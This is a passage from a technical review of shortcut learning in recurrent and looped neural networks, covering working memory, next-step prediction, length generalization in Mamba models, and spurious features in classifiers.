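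A limit cycle is an attractor, so these results are stronger evidence against a preference for steady states than against a preference for attractors. The slow drift is a real transient, and a network that relies on it would probably respond at the wrong time if the required delay changed.

### Memories that fade but resist noise

A network can also store what it saw in slowly drifting activity. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching trained networks of 1,000 units to report the sum of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, shown one at a time with a delay after each.

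They trained the networks with a modified version of FORCE instead of BPTT. This method adjusts only the readout weights, using a fast form of linear regression. Fixed random connections feed the readouts back into the network, so adjusting the readout weights also changes the effective recurrent weights, but only by a matrix of rank 3. The results therefore don't show what the full gradient would find, but they do show which memories can satisfy a strict training target, because one readout had to stay constant throughout each delay.

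To identify the type of memory, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped trials at the end of the first delay and let the network run freely for ten times the length of a trial. The 1,524 trained networks divided into four groups:

| What happened in the free run | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The state stayed at a fixed point that stored the digit | 703 | 46% |
| The state drifted to a fixed point that did not store the digit | 534 | 35% |
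| The state entered a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| The state drifted to a fixed point or entered a cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

More than half of the networks thus kept the readout constant during the delay while their state changed. In the second group, the state moved along a slow manifold, a surface on which activity changes gradually, and the readout combined the units' changing activity into a steady value. Even when the training target covers the whole delay, a network can learn a memory that fades afterwards.

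The networks in the first group were unaffected when the delay became five times longer. Those that drifted along a slow manifold retained the digit for up to twice the original delay, then gradually lost it. By the definition based on longer delays, the drifting networks had learned a mild shortcut.

Noise in the first digit reversed the ranking. Modest noise ruined the memory in the networks with a fixed point for each digit, while the drifting networks tolerated noise stronger than the stimulus. Ghazizadeh and Ching traced the failures to noise that builds up while the network is viewing the digit. This noise can push the state into the basin of the wrong fixed point, which then holds the wrong answer as firmly as it would have held the right one. A slow manifold has no competing fixed points to capture the state. The comparison covers only noise in the stimulus, so fixed points could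 still be better at removing disturbances that arise during the delay.

The type of memory also depended on the strength of the random feedback from the readouts, which was chosen before training. Networks with strong feedback tended to store each digit at a fixed point, while those with weak feedback developed only slow manifolds and limit cycles.

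## Does learning to predict the next observation teach the underlying process?

In most of the memory tasks so far, an experimenter chose the target, but many networks instead learn to predict the next observation in a raw sequence. In the broadest wording, Brownell blames "gradient descent on predictive tasks" in general, which includes this kind of training. Predicting far ahead requires some model of whatever produces the observations, such as the layout of a maze or the pull of gravity on a planet, but predicting one step ahead often requires much less.

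### How far copying gets

In a signal that follows a smooth wave and repeats every 100 steps, neighbouring values are so close that predicting each value by copying the previous one gives a mean squared error of only 0.39% of the signal's variance. Copying needs no memory, because training usually supplies the true previous value at every step. This practice, called teacher forcing, also prevents a mistake at one step from affecting the next.

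A better rule continues the straight line through the last two values:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1)

This cuts the error to 0.0016%. The exact rule for the wave is almost the same:

x(t+1) = 1.996x(t) − x(t−1)

In a free run, a predictor uses each prediction as its next input. The three rules behave very differently when run this way. The table gives the mean squared error as a share of the signal's variance, so always guessing the average would score 100%.

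| Rule | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last value | 0.39% | 38% | 200% | 400% |
| Continue the straight line | 0.0016% | 4.6% | 143% | 1,426% |
| Exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the 17th step onwards, copying is less accurate than guessing the average. The straight line is about 250 times more accurate than copying at one step, but more than three times worse than copying at 50 steps. It differs from the exact rule by only 0.2% in one weight, and one-step training provides little signal to correct that difference.

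Noise can even make copying more accurate than the exact rule. If each observation carries independent noise, copying leaves the noise variance unchanged, while the exact rule multiplies it by about 5. Copying predicts the next true value better once the noise variance exceeds about 0.1% of the signal variance. A network could beat both rules by averaging over many past values, but it would have to learn a longer memory.

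The same problem arises when a network learns to imitate actions. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 50 steps, then accelerates for 50. A network that sees the driver's previous action can repeat it and be right on 98 of the 99 steps after the first. It is wrong only when the light changes, which is the only step where it needs the light to predict the action. When the network drives, it repeats its own previous action and never releases the brake.

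Copying the last observation also leaves little room for improvement on more realistic data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. For predictions one step ahead, assuming that a planet would stay where it was gave 0.15% of the error of guessing the orbit's average position. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it gave 29%.

### Maps that need longer predictions

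The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which are active mainly when an animal is in a particular place. During sleep, these cells repeat sequences of activity from waking journeys, a phenomenon called replay. Replay is close to a free run because the senses provide almost no input to copy.

Daniel Levenstein and colleagues studied which kinds of predictive training produce replay in *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*. A simulated agent moved around a small world of coloured tiles, and a recurrent network predicted what the agent would see. The documentation for their software, pRNN's *Models*, describes three main types of network:

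- A next-step network receives the current view and movement, and predicts the next view.
- A masked network receives a view only once every k + 1 steps but must predict the view at every step. By default, it still receives the movements in between.
- A rollout network predicts the next k views at every step, before receiving any of them.

With k = 5, a masked network goes five steps without a new view to copy. To predict well, it has to keep the agent's position in its hidden state and update that position after each movement.

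All the forms of predictive training produced units that responded to particular places, but replay appeared only in networks that had recurrent connections, received the agent's head direction and predicted several steps ahead. These networks formed a continuous attractor with the geometry of the environment. In a later conference abstract, *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation* (2025), Levenstein and colleagues report that next-step prediction did not produce such a map, and that the map was critical for replay without input. Rollout networks formed the map from less sensory data.

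In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), Levenstein recalls that an early network learned to predict and developed place cells but did not produce replay. The team was stuck until it tried predicting sequences.

Place cells are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a map. If every place looks different, a unit can respond to the view alone, and its response will disappear when the view does. Predicting further ahead was not enough by itself, because the network also needed a signal for which way the agent was facing. Brownell's networks had no comparable signal for moving their state.

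*Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) describes a model that learns to predict its next input and shows replay, but replay alone does not prove that a network has learned a map. A network can replay a fixed sequence by storing the links between successive patterns, as the Hebbian networks discussed earlier do. The replays in Levenstein's networks included paths the agent had never taken, which is harder to explain without a map.

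### A maze in which one step is enough

Jude and Hennig (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about one-step prediction in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*. They trained a network of 380 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have learned gates that control what each unit keeps or forgets. The network predicted the next wall colours as an agent moved through a T-shaped maze. The network received the current colours but no information about position or movement.

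A high or low tone halfway up the stem of the T indicated which way the agent would turn five steps later. The colours after the turn depended on the tone, so the network could predict them only by remembering the tone. The network learned the task perfectly, and Jude and Hennig report that it formed discrete attractors resembling place cells.

The two studies differ in what the current observation leaves out. In the T-maze, predicting even one step ahead required memory, because the view at the junction did not show which way the agent would turn. The network also did not need a movement signal, because the tone determined which of the two routes the agent took. Levenstein's agent moved around an open space, where a useful map must represent many possible routes. Simpler recurrent networks, including ones with a different type of gate, did not perform well on Jude and Hennig's task, so the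 LSTM's gates probably helped too.

The evidence for attractors in the T-maze is also weaker. Jude and Hennig inferred them from the units' place fields and from a decoder that estimated the agent's position from the network's activity. They did not look for fixed points or test whether the activity returned after a disturbance. When they stopped the agent at the junction and kept showing the network the same view, the decoded position moved down the cued arm and back to the start. If the junction were an attractor under that input, the position should have stayed there. This looks more like a stored sequence that the network can continue without new observations than a set of stable places, though continuing such a sequence is still more than copying.

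What a network learns depends on the agent's experience as well as the training target. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent model to predict the next location in a branching maze with 127 locations. They used the same architecture and loss for agents that explored widely and agents that mostly headed for a reward. The explorers' models learned the maze's transitions better, and their internal states matched its layout more closely. However, each model received its current location and intended action, which together determine the next location exactly. The study therefore shows that one-step training can organise a representation, but not that the network could keep track of its location without being given it.

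### When training supplies the answer so far

Teacher forcing can also create a shortcut in a task that seems to require planning. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several arms extend from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and must write out the path from start to goal one node at a time.

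Only the first move is difficult, because after that each node has one onward connection. During training, the network receives the correct path up to the node it must predict, so it can predict every later node by finding the previous one in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

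For example, with five arms and four nodes to predict after the start, a network that guesses the first node and then follows the connections gets 80% of the nodes right when it is given the correct path so far. When it has to produce the whole path by itself, it succeeds only 20% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in transformers, which process earlier inputs directly instead of carrying a single hidden state, and in Mamba, a modern recurrent architecture. They trained each network on 200,000 graphs until it fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d for d arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. Given a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where the networks had difficulty fitting even the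 training data.

In the star puzzle, the error comes at the first step. Once a network had the correct first node, it could usually complete even paths of length 40. In the wave example, by contrast, errors compound. Even a network that has learned a task well, with a 1% chance of error at each step, has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat also makes the first node harder to learn. The intended solution is to trace the path back from the goal, and the network could learn each step from the later nodes. Once the cheat predicts those nodes, only the first one still provides a useful error signal, and the network predicts it correctly only if every step of the backward search is right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the network would have to search 100,000 combinations. They acknowledge an exception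 for a network that tends to reuse one operation at every step, which would have only ten possibilities to try.

Two changes to training support their explanation. The first replaced the supplied path with uninformative symbols, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. Networks usually failed to learn this, but they succeeded on some easier graphs, where predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal. The second change was to train networks to give the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Each node then has only one possible predecessor, so following connections is the correct solution, and even networks trained from scratch could learn it. In the forward direction, following connections fails only because it doesn't determine the first node.

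The failure depends heavily on the details of training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that networks can learn the puzzle with teacher forcing in some other settings. In an *FAQ* on the original paper, Nagarajan expects that mixing paths of different lengths would also solve the problem, probably because short paths let the network learn the backward search gradually. Nagarajan doesn't dispute that existing language models can solve the puzzle, and notes that ordinary language has branching continuations, which make this kind of cheat less reliable. The experiment is good evidence that next-step training can fail to use information in the data, but it only weakly supports the claim that such training cannot teach planning.

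### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network can predict many steps ahead without learning the process in a form it can use elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of copying the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

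To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, produced a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and none was close to Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered the correct law in all five samples, so the force data contained enough information to recover it.

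Vafa and colleagues tested recurrent networks on a simpler problem than the orbit test, which they did not repeat with these networks. An agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the network predicts the agent's next move. To predict which moves are possible, the network has to track the agent's position by adding up past moves.

They then trained each network further on small datasets that assigned an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, to each position. A network that organises what it has learned by position should give any two sequences the same label if they end in the same place, but should not systematically do so if they end in different places. In the table, a score of 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

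| Network | Same position, untrained | Same position, trained | Different positions, untrained | Different positions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Next-step training improved both scores in every recurrent network, and the LSTM came closest to using the true position. So prediction taught these networks something about the underlying state, though incompletely. The recurrent networks had no such clear advantage on the game Othello, where the state is a full board instead of a position on a line.

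Before the labelling test, every network's top prediction for the next move was always legal. This doesn't show that the networks were tracking anything, because staying put is legal everywhere, and a network that always predicted "stay" would also get a perfect score.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. On the line, the three middle positions all allow every move, so a network can predict which moves are allowed next without distinguishing between them. The positions differ in later moves, because an agent reaches the right-hand end after three moves to the right from the second position and after two from the third. Training on whole sequences therefore provides some signal for keeping the positions apart, but only when the agent reaches an end.

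### Forces or ellipses?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the orbit result came from design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned code. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated codes. Even after training, the codes gave only a rough map of space, and a network can hardly calculate gravity without accurate distances.

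Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, but the networks' errors then grew rapidly in free run, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely solved this, because it trained the networks to predict from slightly wrong positions, like those they produce and then take as input in free run. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and with that amount the continuous version consistently outperformed the one with bins.

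They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how well a linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity from its activity. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, a network can continue the straight line between them and add a correction for gravity. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

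r(t+1) = 2r(t) − r(t−1) + F(t)Δt²

where F is the force per unit of mass. This is the straight-line rule from the wave example with the missing term added. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it.

The ellipse-fitting networks made more accurate long-range predictions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute this to their greater resistance to noise, which fits the earlier calculation that a rule based on two values amplifies noise. Fitting ellipses is therefore the more robust solution when the test is a longer free run. It would become a shortcut if orbits stopped being ellipses, for example after a second heavy star was added. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that the force-based networks would predict better after such changes, but they did not test this.

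Their task was also easier than the original one. Every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received directly. Even if the force can be read from a network's activity, the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues' test of learning a new task from a few examples comes closer to showing whether it does, but nobody has yet run it on the networks with two visible positions.

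## Why do recurrent language models fail on sequences longer than their training data?

Language models learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier token, so the memory they need grows with the text. A recurrent language model compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, so in principle it can process text of any length. But many recurrent models predict much worse once a text runs well past the length of their training sequences.

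Mamba-2 is among the most studied of these models. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write its update as

h(t) = α(t)·h(t−1) + Δ(t)·B(t)·x(t)

Here x(t) is the new content, B(t) is the pattern under which the model stores it, and Δ(t) sets how strongly it is stored. The factor α(t), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the state that the model keeps at each step. It plays the same role as a in the one-unit example, except that the model computes a new value from each token. Old content should therefore fade, and the equation treats every position in the text the same way.

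### Past the training length

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, used perplexity to measure prediction quality at each position in the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Extra context should lower perplexity or leave it unchanged. They count a model as length-generalising if its perplexity never rises above the lowest value it reached within the training length. Several released Mamba-2 models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, failed this test. Among models trained from scratch, longer training sequences helped, and larger models needed longer sequences.

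The failure appeared only after long training. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences handled longer ones well until it had seen more than roughly 13 billion tokens, about 7.5 times the compute-optimal number (the amount that makes best use of a given computing budget). Stopping early would have avoided the problem, whereas in the linear networks of Bordelon and colleagues it left the memory too short.

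A model that used only the latest 2,048 tokens would have no trouble with long texts, so earlier text must be harming how these models handle recent text. To measure how much the earlier text changes a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had each model predict the next token twice, once from the whole text and once with everything before position t removed. Effective Remembrance, their measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the whole text gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the recent text alone gives 90% and 10%, the value is 0.3.

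At 8,192 tokens, removing just a few tokens from the start of the sequence greatly changed the largest Mamba-2 model's predictions, although the opening words of a long text should hardly affect what comes next. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model depends too much on the beginning. Instability could also explain part of the effect, since a model in an unfamiliar state might change its prediction after almost any disturbance.

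The states do become unlike those seen in training. In a 130-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. In a unit that kept everything and received random inputs, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so it would exactly double over this fourfold increase. Most of the drift came from a few of the model's heads, the separate memories that run in parallel within each layer.

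Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain this failure with the unexplored states hypothesis. A recurrent model's prediction depends on the current token and the current state. The tokens at position 5,000 are much like those at position 500, but the states may not be. Training starts every sequence from a state of zeros and stops after 2,048 tokens, so the model is never trained to predict from the states that come later. With enough training, it overfits to the states that occur during training.

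### Training from a different starting state

If the hypothesis is right, training on short sequences should be enough, provided that they start from more realistic states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state, giving the released models 100 extra training steps with each:

| Starting state | Result |
|---|---|
| Random numbers with one fixed spread | Slight improvement in a 370-million-parameter model, none in larger ones |
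| Random numbers matched to the mean and spread of real final states in each head | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million parameters, but the 1.3-billion model still failed |
| Final state from an unrelated sequence ("state passing") | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the preceding piece of the same text | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |

The last method is standard truncated BPTT. Training with it for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, raised the working length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

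State passing is the most informative of the four methods. It did not lengthen the training sequences, and each sequence started from a state left by unrelated text, so the model could not have learned long-range connections this way. Results improved as the starting states became more like real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the extra training also changed the states, so that their spread stopped growing after 2,048 tokens. Starting with a memory of irrelevant text also rewards a model for forgetting, so state passing could have worked even if the original cause was a failure to forget.

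The repaired models could have reached low perplexity even if they ignored everything except recent text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested for this with passkey retrieval, in which a model must recall a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token examples with matched random starting states, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved the number perfectly at 256,000 tokens. Copying was harder. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right at 300 tokens, and 47% with state passing.

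### Too much memory

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stuffed Mamba* that recurrent models fail on longer sequences because they don't forget enough. In their account, the state is so large relative to the training sequences that the model can do well in training by keeping nearly everything. In longer texts, the stored tokens then interfere with one another.

Each head in Mamba-2 stores tokens under patterns of 128 numbers, and at most 128 of these patterns can be perpendicular to one another. With random patterns and no forgetting, interference would be as strong as the wanted signal after about 128 tokens. Real models do much better because they have many heads and store some tokens more strongly than others, but their state still has limited capacity.

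In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that three of the eight heads they plotted still retained over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, about 69% would remain after a million tokens. Passkey retrieval was nearly perfect within 8,000 tokens in all but the smallest model, and poor or zero beyond 16,000, even when the number appeared near the end. Gradual forgetting would not explain this failure, because it would leave recent passkeys retrievable.

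Chen and colleagues report that the released models were trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report 2,048. The lower figure is probably right because Gu co-designed Mamba. If so, retrieval kept working up to about four times the training length.

The most direct evidence for this account came from changing the update without retraining. Chen and colleagues multiplied α by 0.9999 and weakened the storage of new tokens by a quarter. Over 8,192 steps, the change to α alone reduces a token's contribution to 44% of what it would otherwise be. Predictions improved on long texts but got somewhat worse on short ones. They also trained a model on 512-token sequences and tested it during training. Retrieval improved within the training length but worsened beyond it, much as in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's 85-million-parameter model.

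In further experiments, models learned to forget only when their training sequences exceeded a threshold that grew in proportion to the size of the state. For the 370-million-parameter model, the threshold was about 62,000 tokens, based on the fitted line. After training on longer sequences, that model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from inputs of 256,000 tokens.

This threshold is hard to reconcile with the success of state passing on 2,048-token sequences, especially since Chen and colleagues already carried the state across 12 sequences by default during training. Different tests may partly explain the discrepancy, since Chen and colleagues required reasonable predictions up to a million tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested only up to 32,000 or 128,000.

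An experiment with images is evidence against the explanation that the state is too large. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models to rebuild a drawing from a stream of patches. Performance collapsed at about four times the training length, whatever the size of the state. When the stream switched to a second drawing, models trained on short sequences replaced the first one faster than models trained on long sequences, so short training had not prevented forgetting. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba adapts its processing speed to the training lengths. However, their models had only 8 state dimensions, compared with 128 in Mamba-2, so the models may never have had the spare capacity that Chen and colleagues describe. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) instead attributes the failure to how the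 matrix that updates the state makes it converge.

The cause is therefore unsettled, but state passing works on several architectures whichever account is right.

### A shortcut without a misleading feature

These models have learned a shortcut, since the intended solution would still work on longer texts. The shortcut relies on a property of the model's own state, which starts at zero and is updated for at most 2,048 tokens in training. It does not rely on a spurious feature of the input, because long texts contain the same kinds of words as short ones.

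This is not an associative solution, however, because the memories last too long rather than fading too soon like Brownell's impulses. It most closely resembles the persistent unit that gave an output of 2 after receiving a second input without a reset.

A running sum modulo 10 shows how a network could fit only the states that occur in training. Suppose the network stores the full total and learns the last digit of every total that occurs in training. If the training sequences have at most 20 digits, the total never exceeds 180, and the network can be perfect on them. After 200 digits the average total is 900, and the readout has not been trained on totals that large. The intended solution stores only the last digit, so it has ten states, all of which occur in training.

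Some architectures may be unable to represent that solution. The ten states form a ring, and each new digit rotates the network's position on it. Mamba-2 can shrink its state but not rotate it. Lahoti and colleagues report that it did no better than guessing on arithmetic tasks, while their Mamba-3, which adds rotations, solved them almost perfectly.

Thornton, Shey and Su (2026), in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, trained several networks on this running sum with sequences of 5 to 20 digits. Mamba was at chance by 100 times the longest training length. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, averaged 96.8% at 10 times that length. At 100,000 times, or two million digits, the best of ten GRU runs reached only 30.3%. Thornton and colleagues' design, which combines recurrent modules with a separate memory, stayed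 at exactly 100% in six of ten runs, while the other four failed or were only partly right. The same network and data can therefore lead to either kind of solution, depending on the random seed. The GRU results show that a test at ten times the training length can miss a failure that appears on longer sequences.

LSTMs did better on a simpler memory task. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of instructions to write a bit, read it back or ignore what follows. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the last write came on average about 10 instructions before a read. In one test, 98% were "ignore", and the gap was often more than 50. A one-layer LSTM made no errors on this test in any of 100 training runs, while transformers made occasional ones. Sequences were 512 symbols long in both training and testing,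 so the test measured generalization to longer gaps, not to longer sequences. The unexplored states hypothesis would predict the LSTM's success, because the memory needs only two states and training visits both constantly.

Recurrent models that degrade on longer sequences can still do better than transformers. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares language models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Mamba, a recurrent model, retrieved 76% of passkeys at 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000. A model based on attention, the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier tokens, retrieved 12% at 2,000 tokens and none at 16,000. Rathjens and colleagues found the reverse with images, where the transformers' training had included every possible position label.

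### Running one block for longer

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. It is a recurrent network whose steps are rounds of computation instead of positions in a text. Running it for more loops than in training is another out-of-distribution test. The extra loops could be useful because harder problems might need them.

Running extra loops helps up to a point. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained networks to follow chains of up to 12 relations between entities, such as the spouse of the performer of a song. With extra loops, a network trained with six loops could follow chains of 14 relations, and one trained with eight could follow 19. But as the loops continued, the network's margin in favour of the right answer peaked and then declined, a failure called overthinking,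 so the right answer was a transient. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline. In language models, *ARLoop* (2026) reports improvement up to the largest number of loops used in training and none beyond it.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why such a window exists. It analyzes a simplified network that must identify which points of a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance that information travels, so with too few loops the network misses distant connections. The output also contains a uniform part, which makes every pair of points look connected.

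If information has not fully spread by the last training loop, the network can lower its error slightly by shrinking the informative part. Suppose that after three training loops 99% of it is left. Because the exponent also roughly triples with each loop, the share left after t loops is 0.99 raised to the power (3ᵗ − 1)/26:

| Loops | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative part left | 99% | 75% | 43% | 8% |

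A bias that hardly matters at the training depth produces false connections at greater depths. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a block trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points with six loops, but failed with more or fewer loops. As in Qian and Pehlevan's recall task, a loss measured at a single time does not penalize errors that appear later.

Small errors that accumulate at a steady rate cannot explain every failure. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, with one loop per swap. Accuracy was 100% on those lengths, 90.6% on 11 to 19 swaps and 4.6% on 20 to 40. If the chance of error were the same at every swap, 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30, so the later updates must be less accurate. A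 model with a larger looped block reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps but fell close to chance on 40 to 80. Ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers scored zero on 20 to 40.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, traced this kind of deterioration to the state. Their networks trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. On inputs of length 30, one network made the correct next step only 5.5% of the time over a stretch in the middle. When they replaced its state with the state from the same loop on a length-20 version of the input, accuracy rose to 83.6%. In another network, the correct entity could still be read from the state after extra loops, but the network could no longer use it for the next step. This is close to the unexplored states hypothesis, but adds that a state can hold the right information in a form that later steps cannot use.

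One remedy is to make the network's state converge to a fixed point. *RD-ViT* (2026) describes an image-labelling network that does this because its update always shrinks differences between states. After training with eight loops, it was equally accurate with 16. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that feeding the input back in at every loop, with suitable normalisation, allows fixed points that are stable and still depend on the input. But Kohli and colleagues found that feeding the input back in did not cure overthinking on their task. A fixed point is also unsuitable when every loop has to advance the state. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of networks that simulate a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change at every step.

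Success on longer sequences does not prove that a network has learned the intended updates. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies the current number by an input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 and then by 5 always gives 6, whatever the starting number, so a network can ignore everything before those two inputs. Their networks extrapolated more often with composite moduli, which allow such cancellations, than with prime ones. With a modulus of 50, one network gave correct answers on longer sequences even though most of the earlier intermediate values could barely be read from its state.

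## How is this related to learning from spurious features?

The word "shortcut" came to recurrent networks from research on classifiers, where it usually means relying on a spurious feature, a part of the input that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach. The language models in the previous section failed without relying on a spurious feature, and so did the fading-trace unit, since the cue was the right thing to respond to. But the two kinds of shortcut are similar enough that some explanations from the larger literature on classifiers may also apply to recurrent networks.

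### Rules that pass the ordinary test

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into nested groups: rules that fit the training data, the subset that also pass the ordinary test on new examples of the same kind, and the smaller subset that also pass out-of-distribution tests. A shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails the out-of-distribution ones.

In one simple demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data favoured shape. A fully connected network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance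 when location no longer predicted the answer. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

A memory network trained on a single delay is similar, because only testing it at a different delay can show whether it holds the memory in a fading trace or a steady state.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part gives information about the answer that the core part lacks, and after deployment it gives none. This definition fits noisy data but excludes the stars and moons example, because shape already determines the answer there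 and location can't add information.

### Simple features and prominent ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training favours simple features. It counted a feature as simpler if a classifier using only that feature could separate two classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Scrambling the photos did not change their answers, although one of the classifiers scored 95.4% when trained on the photos alone.

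This preference can lower accuracy when the simple feature predicts less well than the others. Shah and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. Networks scored about 95% on new data, but 50% when the simple feature was scrambled. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100%. In related tests where every feature predicted perfectly, GRUs also relied only on the simplest one, so recurrent networks can take this kind of shortcut too.

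A feature can also be easy to use because it is prominent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. A background that fills most of a photo is more available than the small bird in front of it. In one test, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost disappeared in networks without nonlinear units.

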